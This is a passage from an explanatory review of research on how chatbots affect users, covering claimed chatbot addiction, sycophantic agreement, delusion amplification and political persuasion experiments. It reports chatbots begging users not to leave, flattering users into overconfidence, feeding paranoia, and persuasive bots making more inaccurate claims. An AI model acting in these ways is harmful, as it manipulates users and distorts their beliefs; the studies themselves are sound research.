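The study isn't evidence of conditioning either, because it didn't measure whether people came back. The chatbot's reply also follows the user's goodbye, so it would reinforce or punish saying goodbye. A user whose chatbot begs them to stay every evening might learn to close the app without saying anything. Judging by the ratings, the cruder tactics could even lose customers. The "one more thing" reply is more worrying, because it held people longest without making them any more inclined to quit.

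Character.AI's users create many of its characters, and a character written as a jealous girlfriend will probably act like one, so a clingy reply may not reflect company policy. Fixed messages are better evidence of what a company intends. Shen and colleagues report that people who tried to delete their Character.AI accounts saw a message saying they would lose "the love that we shared".

### What do people who say they are addicted describe?

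Some users have no doubt that they are dependent. In their study of Reddit, Shen and colleagues analysed 334 posts and comments by people who described their own use of chatbots as addictive. They identified three types:

- **Escapist roleplay** (125 cases). People became absorbed in stories and characters that they made up with a chatbot, and often preferred them to real life.
- **Pseudosocial companion** (86 cases). People became attached to a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. Many were lonely.
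- **Epistemic rabbit hole** (13 cases). People couldn't stop asking questions, and told themselves that this was productive.

The remaining entries had no clear type. The researchers think that in all three types, the chatbot acts like a genie, giving people exactly what they ask for with almost no effort.

Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 109 described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts or behaviour. In 63, chatbot use interfered with the rest of the person's life. In 45, people had tried and failed to cut down, and in 38 they felt bad when they couldn't use a chatbot. One person kept deleting an app and reinstalling it, and felt physical pain in their chest when doing anything else. These four symptoms are standard signs of behavioural addiction. Tolerance, another standard sign, was missing in its usual form, because people didn't typically need more and more time to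 get the same effect, though some started using chatbots for a wider range of things.

These accounts are the best evidence so far that some people have a serious problem, but they can't show how many. The researchers searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", then kept only the posts where people said they had the problem themselves. The sample therefore left out people who use chatbots heavily and happily, as well as people with a problem who never posted about it. This selection also makes it unsurprising that the posts describe symptoms of addiction, because people who call themselves addicted have probably heard what addiction is supposed to be like.

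### Is "chatbot addiction" a sound category?

In a 2025 paper that Shen and colleagues discuss, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux argued that dependence on chatbots isn't an addiction, because researchers have too little evidence that users suffer bad consequences or become unable to function normally. A questionnaire can classify people as dependent because they use ChatGPT every day and would miss it, but many people also use their glasses every day and would miss them.

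The World Health Organization's criteria for gaming disorder give some idea of what a stricter definition would require. A person must have lost control over gaming, put it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continued despite bad consequences, typically for a year. Even this diagnosis remains controversial. Chatbot addiction has no agreed definition, although researchers have already published several scales for measuring it.

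Shen and colleagues reply that their posts contain the harms the critics couldn't find, such as neglected schoolwork and relationships. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks nobody is affected, but it is less persuasive as a case for a new disorder. Only 63 of the 334 entries (about one in five) described chatbots interfering with the rest of life. The researchers also had only the users' own accounts, and no clinician had assessed the users.

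The critics could also ask whether people are addicted to the chatbot itself, since for some it may have worsened an existing problem rather than caused a new one. Twenty-two of the entries mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which means fantasising so much that it disrupts a person's life. One person had struggled with it for a long time before a chatbot made it far more intense.

The methods that helped people stop support the same conclusion. In 18 of 19 entries about replacing escapist roleplay with a similar activity or a hobby, such as writing or drawing, the user said it had helped. Making real friends helped all four people in the companion group who mentioned it, but none of the three in the roleplay group. The numbers are tiny, and people who failed to stop may have been less likely to write about their methods. Still, the results fit the finding that a reinforcer has less effect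 when other rewards are available. They also suggest that the roleplayers mostly wanted stories, while the lonely users mostly wanted company. If so, a single diagnosis of "chatbot addiction" might not be much use to a therapist.

Researchers could make progress without settling on a name. They could follow a broad sample of new users for a year and record their sleep, work, time with friends and any failed attempts to cut down. If some people's lives got worse only after their chatbot use rose, and improved when they stopped, critics would have the evidence of impairment they say is missing.

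## What does a chatbot's agreement do to a user's beliefs and behaviour?

Someone who skipped a friend's wedding asks a chatbot whether that was selfish, and it replies that they did the right thing. If the chatbot only agrees, it gives the user no new reasons, but they may still come away more certain that they were right.

Becoming more confident when someone agrees can be sensible, because agreement is evidence if that person is more likely to agree when the user is right. Suppose a user is 60% sure they did nothing wrong, and asks a sister who sides with them 80% of the time when they're right and 40% of the time when they're wrong. Her agreement is twice as likely if they're right, so it doubles the odds from 1.5 to 1 to 3 to 1, and the user should now be 75% sure. A chatbot that agrees 90% of the time regardless should leave them at 60%, so a user who treats its agreement like the sister's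 will become overconfident.

### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who behaved badly. Readers had voted against the poster in every post selected, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. When asked for general advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of dubious actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

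The paper's headline figure is that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do. This appears to be an average of gaps in percentage points, since a percentage increase can't be calculated from the forum's baseline of zero. The figures for advice and dubious actions also leave out replies that didn't clearly take a side. A typical model took a clear side on only about 900 of the 3,027 requests for advice.

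These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones don't seem to be worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy.

### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng's team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, people imagined they had written one of the Reddit posts, then read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

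| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right (agreeing minus disagreeing reply) | Willingness to repair (agreeing minus disagreeing reply) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person, 75% of those the chatbot had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had backed. People also trusted the agreeing chatbot more and rated its answers more highly. They trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced their judgement about as much either way.

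How large these effects look depends on the comparison. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed one chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 1.04 points are therefore the difference between supporting users and criticising them, and we can't tell how much of it came from each. The agreeing chatbot was the realistic one, since it endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

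In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the wrong. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. If so, the agreeing chatbot did them no harm, and the one that disagreed may have talked them into an apology they didn't owe.

The "dependence" in the paper's title also refers only to what people said they would do. Those who got agreement said they were about 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions, but the researchers didn't check whether anyone did. Another user study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), counted messages as well as asking for ratings. People rated an "objective" chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic version 4.47, but had about as many exchanges with each (3.57 and 3.28 respectively). Approval made people like the chatbot more but didn't make them use it more, at least within one short discussion.

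### Agreement about politics

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were also more likely to think they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Given a choice, people preferred the sycophantic chatbots, which they considered unbiased, to the disagreeable ones, which they considered highly biased.

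Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments. The shifts came from chatbots that researchers had made more sycophantic or more disagreeable than usual, and even those didn't always have an effect.

The chatbots' one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This is the most useful finding for understanding conditioning, because it means the change in belief came mostly from something close to persuasion, though with facts picked to suit the user.

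### Compared with no chatbot at all

In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, each of 1,500 people made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give another person, or how much to contribute to a shared pot. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

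People who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together after talking to the ordinary chatbot than people who decided alone. This happened even though the chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. If agreement entrenches people, the two sides should have ended up further apart, as 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment had predicted.

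The extra-sycophantic version brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it didn't push them significantly further apart than having no chatbot. People also found it less useful and enjoyable. This suggests companies wouldn't gain much by making their chatbots flatter people more, though people might still dislike a chatbot that flattered them less.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot helped because even slanted advice contains information. Someone who wants to put all their savings into shares might hear five points in favour and three against, and may well buy fewer shares if they hadn't thought of those three. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 SD. It also made them more confident on all types of question, including matters of taste, where nobody can check whether the confidence was deserved.

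These results are compatible with Cheng's, because agreement can make people more stubborn than criticism does without making them more stubborn than no response would. The subject probably matters too. Dividing money with a stranger threatens most people's self-image less than an argument with a friend does, so they may be more willing to hear the other side when the subject is money. The obvious next step is to repeat the live-chat experiment on real conflicts, adding a third group who write about their conflict but get no reply.

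### When the examples are chosen to fit

Even without flattery, a chatbot can mislead a perfectly rational user by choosing examples that fit what the user already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this mathematically and tests it with a puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to work out the rule behind them. The rule is that all three numbers must be even, but it's tempting to guess that they must also go up by two.

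Suppose a user considers these two rules equally likely, and that one in ten random sets of even numbers would happen to go up by two. (I.e. if the true rule is "any even numbers", a set like 8-10-12 has a probability of 0.1.) After seeing 8-10-12, the user's confidence in "up by two" should be

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91%

and a second such set brings it to 99%. But this calculation assumes that the rule produced the examples. If the chatbot picked them because the user had said "up by two", it would have shown the same numbers under either rule, and the user should still be at 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove that a population of such users gets no closer to the truth, while each user grows surer of their own first guess.

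In the experiment, 557 people tried the puzzle over three rounds with one of five versions of GPT-5.1:

| What the chatbot did | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed even numbers that contradicted the user's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the user's thinking | 11.8% |
| Showed even numbers that fitted the user's guess | 8.4% |
| Had no special instructions about which numbers to show | 5.9% |

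The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. But the ordinary version might have done badly for reasons other than agreement, such as showing numbers similar to the first set. The difference between the versions that confirmed and contradicted people's guesses could also be due to chance (p = 0.14). The version told to praise people did no worse than the ordinary one, which again suggests that one-sided evidence misleads people more than compliments do.

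Knowing that chatbots flatter people should help users resist the flattery, but it may not be enough. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did, perhaps because they had learned to discount the flattery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates an ideally rational user who suspects that a chatbot is sycophantic but doesn't know how sycophantic. This user quickly recognises the sycophancy of a chatbot that validates everything, but a subtler one can still make them increasingly confident in something false. Real people are less rational than the simulated user, but they can also stop using the chatbot and ask a friend.

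### How a small bias can grow

So far the chatbot has been echoing one person's views. A model can also pick up a slight bias that many people share, exaggerate it, and pass it on to others. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, demonstrated this in three steps:

1. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
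2. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers. Shown new sets, the program answered "more sad" 65% of the time.
3. Fifty new people did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets, each time giving an answer, seeing the program's answer, and deciding whether to change theirs. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the program's, rose from 51% "more sad" in the first block to 61% in the last.

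The program exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were unreliable. If a set of faces is too hard to read and 53% of past answers were "more sad", the best prediction is "more sad" every time. When the researchers trained the program on random answers with this slight bias, it always answered "more sad". When they trained it on almost entirely correct answers with the same bias, the bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

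People didn't exaggerate the bias in this way. When a group of people took the program's place, the final group's answers hardly moved. Participants also changed their answer more often when they disagreed with the program (33% of the time) than when they disagreed with a person (11%). Participants who were told that the program was a person still picked up its bias, but less of it.

The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing any of the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

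Training a chatbot could exaggerate raters' slight preference for flattery in the same way, so these experiments matter to the debate about agreement. But they don't test agreement itself. Neither system was a chatbot or flattered anyone, and the face program changed people's judgement by disagreeing with them. The loop also ran only once, since nobody trained a new program on the final group's answers. In another task, an accurate program made people's own judgements more accurate, so the loop can also help people.

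### Long conversations and delusions

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that could run within a single conversation. "Folie à deux" is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. Suppose an employee suspects that colleagues are plotting against them, and a chatbot that has learned to please users treats the suspicion as reasonable. The employee takes the fluent, confident reply as independent confirmation and puts the suspicion more strongly. Because the chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, its next one goes further too. If the employee also starts seeing friends less, they have less contact with the people most likely to tell them they're wrong.

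Dohnány and colleagues call this bidirectional belief amplification. They tested it in 300 simulated conversations, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing the worried employee and another playing a chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had assigned both copies their characters, and a language model readily continues whatever it's given. The simulation shows that chatbots can be drawn into a user's paranoia, but not how a real employee would respond.

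The evidence from real people is mainly individual cases. Dohnány and colleagues cite press reports of delusions, suicide and attempted killing, including a BBC report on a chatbot that encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen. Two members of the team have seen similar patterns in British patients with emerging psychosis or mania. The team says it's hard to infer causes from such reports and that nobody knows how common the problem is.

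The most obvious difficulty is that becoming ill may make people use chatbots more. Someone becoming manic may be awake and full of ideas at four in the morning, when there is only a chatbot to talk to. People with psychiatric conditions are also lonelier on average, which Dohnány and colleagues think leads to longer and more frequent chats. Hundreds of pages of conversation before a breakdown could therefore be an early symptom. They could equally have made a mild illness severe, and in some people both are probably true.

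Some of the reported cases could also be coincidences. Suppose two in every 10,000 people develop psychosis in a given year. Among a billion chatbot users, that would be 200,000 people even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have told a chatbot about their delusions. But if chatbots caused another 10,000 cases, press reports wouldn't reveal the increase.

Better case reports would give dates, so that doctors could see whether the strange beliefs or the heavy chatbot use came first, and whether the patient improved after stopping use without any other change in treatment. A randomised trial would be better still. Giving people at risk of psychosis a chatbot designed to feed their delusions would be unethical, but researchers could recruit at-risk people who already use a chatbot, leave half with their usual one, and give the rest a version that gently questions unusual beliefs.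 If the second group had fewer or milder episodes, the usual chatbot's way of responding would be at least part of the cause.

### Is approval a reward, evidence or both?

A chatbot's approval might act as reinforcement, making people talk to it more because approval is pleasant. It might also make them surer of their views because they take it as a sign that they're right, which is a different process from reinforcement. The experiments suggest that both could happen at once. In Rathje's study, validation made conversations enjoyable, while selected facts changed opinions.

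The evidence explanation has some further support. In one of Cheng's experiments, agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, as we would expect if they took agreement as evidence. But people may also call an adviser objective because it agreed with them. The reward explanation has weaker support. People say they would return to an agreeable chatbot, but none of these studies measured whether they did, and people enjoyed the extra-sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one.

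An experiment could separate the two by making approval worthless as evidence. People would discuss a planned tram line with a chatbot that gives no facts. Each time they offered an opinion, a random draw would decide whether the chatbot agreed warmly or replied neutrally. It would agree 80% of the time for half the participants and 20% of the time for the other half. Half of each group would know about the draw, and the rest would think the chatbot was judging their opinions on merit. A week later, a researcher would ask everyone privately how sure they were of their views. Everyone could also keep using the chatbot without being paid.

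| | People who know about the draw | People who don't |
|---|---|---|
| If approval is evidence | Frequent agreement doesn't make them surer | Frequent agreement makes them surer |
| If approval is a reward | Frequent agreement brings them back more often | Frequent agreement brings them back more often |

If both are true, the predictions in both rows should hold. The private interview matters because people may learn to say what earns approval without believing it, as in the old experiments on verbal conditioning. Switching everyone to neutral replies later would test for extinction.

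The behaviour of the people who know about the draw is the hardest to interpret. Praise may feel hollow when they know it's random, in which case they wouldn't come back for it even if sincere-sounding praise is a powerful reward. The researchers would need either to ask how much each group enjoyed the agreement and compare visits only between people who enjoyed it about equally, or to find a form of praise that people like even when they know it means nothing.

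## How persuasive are chatbots told to change someone's mind, and why?

Researchers have also studied chatbots told to persuade users of a position rather than agree with them. In the largest experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes shifts people's views by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Chatbots are now more persuasive than champion debaters in typed conversation, apparently because they can supply much more information in the same time.

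### The standard experiment

In most of these experiments, participants rate from 0 to 100 how far they agree with a statement, such as "Britain should build more nuclear power stations". They then exchange messages for several minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group does the same, except that its chatbot talks about something unrelated to politics. As in the tram example, the effect is the gap between the groups' final ratings, usually after adjusting for each person's first rating.

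A 10-point effect is an average, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 10 points, or one person in five might have moved by 50 while the rest didn't move.

Much of this research builds on the 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and GPT-4 then argued against it. The result was surprising because many psychologists thought people held such beliefs to meet emotional needs, so facts wouldn't change their minds. The experiment left open whether chatbots could also shift ordinary political opinions, and which part of the conversation made it persuasive.

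### What makes a chatbot more persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared 19 models on 707 political issues. They collected about 77,000 responses from UK adults, many of whom took part more than once. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, and the average version of the chatbot moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers then looked at what made some versions more persuasive than others:

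| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message to read | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several replies | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for companies' own models |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
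| Information about the user | 0.4 |

More computing power increased persuasiveness most clearly among models that the researchers had trained for conversation themselves, all in the same way. It made no reliable difference among models that companies had trained by their own methods. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. How a company trains its model after the initial stage therefore seems to matter more than the model's size.

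The software that picks replies is a reward model that the researchers trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small version of Llama, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations didn't significantly help.

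Personalisation did surprisingly little, given how much people worry about it. The researchers gave the chatbots each person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender, party and other details, but no method added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Unlike Hackenburg's much larger study, it found no clear gain from interaction either. Perhaps a profile adds little when the person is already telling the chatbot what they think.

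The researchers also randomly gave the chatbot one of eight instructions about how to argue. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Some well-known techniques did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking about people's experiences and listening without judgement).

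To find out why, the team counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested, and 75% among companies' own models.

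These are correlations, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims itself. An instruction to use evidence might also make a chatbot sound more authoritative or write longer replies.

### More claims, less accuracy

The chatbots' claims were fairly accurate. Software with access to web search rated 81% of them as more accurate than not, and the team had checked the software's ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. But the most persuasive versions tended to be the least accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

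Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they started out disagreeing. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% would be inaccurate. The average version made fewer than 6, of which 16% were inaccurate.

False claims don't seem to make these chatbots more persuasive. The researchers told one version of Llama to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than the version told to use facts. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a co-author, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). He thinks the chatbots make false claims because a chatbot that has to keep making claims eventually runs out of good ones.

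This is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests a chatbot could be persuasive without being inaccurate. But Rand also points out, in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), that arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

### Voters before an election

People may give up an opinion about a minor policy more easily than their choice of presidential candidate. In December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them.

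The chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, according to Science in Poland. Other coverage of the study gives the second figure as 1.5. These effects are small, but roughly four times those of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The comparison is only approximate because the ads were tested in earlier experiments with different participants.

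The effect was nearly three times as large among more than 1,500 Canadians who talked to chatbots supporting Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in the week before the April 2025 election. Scientific American reports similarly large effects among 2,100 people in Poland. The largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. One plausible explanation is that most Americans had already heard the main arguments about Trump many times, while few had heard any about psychedelics.

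In the Canadian experiment, stopping the chatbot from referring to facts cut its effect by more than half. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that facts help persuade people, because the researchers removed the suspected cause themselves. Some of the effect remained, so facts can't have been the whole explanation.

The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. The influence was therefore open, but this also means the experiments can't show what would happen in a real campaign, where people could close the chat.

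### Against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models with increasingly skilled human persuaders, who, unlike adverts, can answer back. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

The researchers found their strongest amateurs through a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues that every group used. The top four in each skilled group won £250 to £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI.

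| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
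| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours, practising with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, but did no better than the tournament winners. Even the most persuasive individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups.

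The coaching tool let debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but they weren't significantly more persuasive. The gain was 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. (The table makes the gain look slightly larger because it draws on separate analyses.)

### What happens when the AI has to type like a person?

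The AI had an advantage in these contests. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. So in one condition, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before replying and limited each reply to about 51 words.

Controlling the length was harder than it sounds, because the models followed instructions about it only loosely. The researchers reset the target every day to correct for earlier errors. If E is the debaters' average length, M is a model's average so far, and p is the share of the conversations already collected, the new target is

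(E − pM) / (1 − p)

For example, if the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words.

With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. People also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. These ratings fell nearly twice as far as those for feeling understood or enjoying the conversation.

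At equal length, the AI argued about as well as an expert who had prepared for weeks. Its lead came from making more claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and after adjusting for it the researchers found no significant difference between humans and AI. The number of *accurate* claims predicted less of the variation (75%). People could also barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with how much people felt their partner had lied (r = 0.05).

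The experiment can't show that claims alone were responsible, because the limits also changed the speed and length of the replies. Still, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words did. It isn't clear why more claims help. Each one may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

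The contest also took place in text chat, which suits AI. Fifty-four words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster. The debaters couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing while they waited for a reply. Canvassers normally talk to people in person, where their manner may count for more. So these results show that AI beats experts in text chat, but we don't yet know whether it would beat them in person.

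### Why did earlier studies find a draw?

A year earlier, AI and humans seemed to be equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 SD in AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. But results varied between the studies by more than chance would explain, so this average doesn't describe a typical comparison very well.

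Their search ended in May 2025. Of the 12 comparisons it found, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single written message rather than a conversation. The AI's main advantage is speed, which hardly matters in a single-message test because a person can take an afternoon to write 200 words.

When Hölbling's team adjusted for several differences between the studies at once, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was about half a standard deviation higher in conversations than in single messages. This fits the later results, but the team estimated five effects from only 12 comparisons. Their estimates also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

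*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) provides better evidence that the models themselves have improved. An earlier study with a similar set-up had found no significant difference between a chatbot and human persuasion. The new study repeated the comparison with models from 2025. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. They also turned more people against a higher minimum wage than a video had in the earlier study (13.6 points compared with 5.9, after adjusting for differences between the samples).

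The videos, however, lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation included more than 600 words from the chatbot. The videos compare better when judged by their effect per minute of a voter's attention, which is a useful measure for someone deciding how to spend a campaign budget.

Chen and colleagues also tested the exact instruction about facts and evidence that Hackenburg's team had used in 2025, but it gave no overall advantage. It slightly helped Claude and Grok but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13. Newer models may already use plenty of facts without prompting, which would leave the instruction little to add, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1 became less persuasive. The number of claims is a good general guide to persuasiveness, but telling a particular model to make more of them may not help.

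### How long do the effects last?

Estimates of how long the persuasion lasts differ widely. Costello's participants were still less convinced of their conspiracy theories two months later. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month. Many of the voters in Lin's experiments still felt the effect a month later, according to Scientific American.

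The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated their opinions. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

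About 15% of the AI's effect remained after ten months. People are therefore unlikely to have merely given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since few would keep that up for so long. The AI's lead over humans also looks less important, because it had shrunk to 1.5 points. A campaign trying to change votes would need to hold its conversations shortly before the election, or repeat them. Nobody knows whether repeating them would add to the effect, because each person in these trials discussed a given issue only once or a few times.

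### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions, because moving a slider on a survey takes little effort. The petitions covered eight causes, including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults.

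Conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation an average of 8p more from a bonus payment. The conversations had weaker effects on a more tedious task, clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money, and those effects depended on a single petition about child poverty.

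The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting them to sign it, with a gain of 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act gained 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies gained 23.7. The versions of the chatbot that taught people the most changed their opinions the most, but didn't get more signatures.

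Opinions also changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. This makes sense if signing depends less on being convinced than on getting round to it, since a keen supporter of nuclear disarmament, for example, may only need to be asked.

Even the information strategy raised signing by 16 points, so the results don't show that information has no effect on action. The effects of all eight strategies were within 7.5 points of each other, which leaves little variation to explain. With only eight strategies in one experiment and 15 versions of the chatbot in the other, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate link between changing opinions and getting signatures.

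Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI with human experts at raising money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

Compared with a control group, people gave about 21p more after talking to the AI and 7p more after talking to a canvasser. The current version of the paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, up from nearly three times in the June version. The ratio isn't very precise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of about 15p is more reliable, with a confidence interval from 11p to 18p.

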